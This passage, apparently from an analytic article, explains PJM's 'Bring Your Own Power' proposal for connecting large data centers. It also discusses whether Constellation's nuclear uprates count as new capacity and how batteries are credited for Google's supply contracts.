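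### PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" proposal

PJM's "Bring Your Own Power" proposal is meant to narrow that gap. A company connecting a very large data center would arrange new generation to match its demand. PJM's board backed this approach in January 2026 as part of a broader plan for large new customers. A company that does not bring enough new capacity could still connect, but it would have to cut its use when supply runs short, before PJM turns to emergency measures that affect everyone. The board also planned a faster connection process for new generation and a special auction for long-term supply contracts.

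The January decision set the direction but left much of the detail to be written. PJM also needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity markets, before it can change its market rules. The most important rules for Google are those that define what counts as new generation and set the date by which it must be running.

An uprate should qualify as new capacity under any reasonable definition, since its added megawatts are as new to the grid as a new plant's. The turbine work at Byron and Braidwood is a harder case, because Constellation announced it years before the proposal. With PJM's usual credit for nuclear plants, the full 890 MW would cover about 850 MW of demand at the hours of greatest need, while the 2,700 MW from existing plants would cover none. If PJM required the new capacity to be ready when a data center opens, most of the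 uprates would come too late for data centers Google connects before 2030, which would have to accept interruptions or find other supply.

This may help explain the hybrid contracts that Constellation began promoting in November. Martucci quotes Dominguez calling them "a new way to pair the existing fleet with incremental capacity", such as batteries. PJM credits a four-hour battery with roughly half its capacity, so covering the 2,700 MW of peak demand that Google's larger contract could serve with batteries alone would take about 5,400 MW of new ones.
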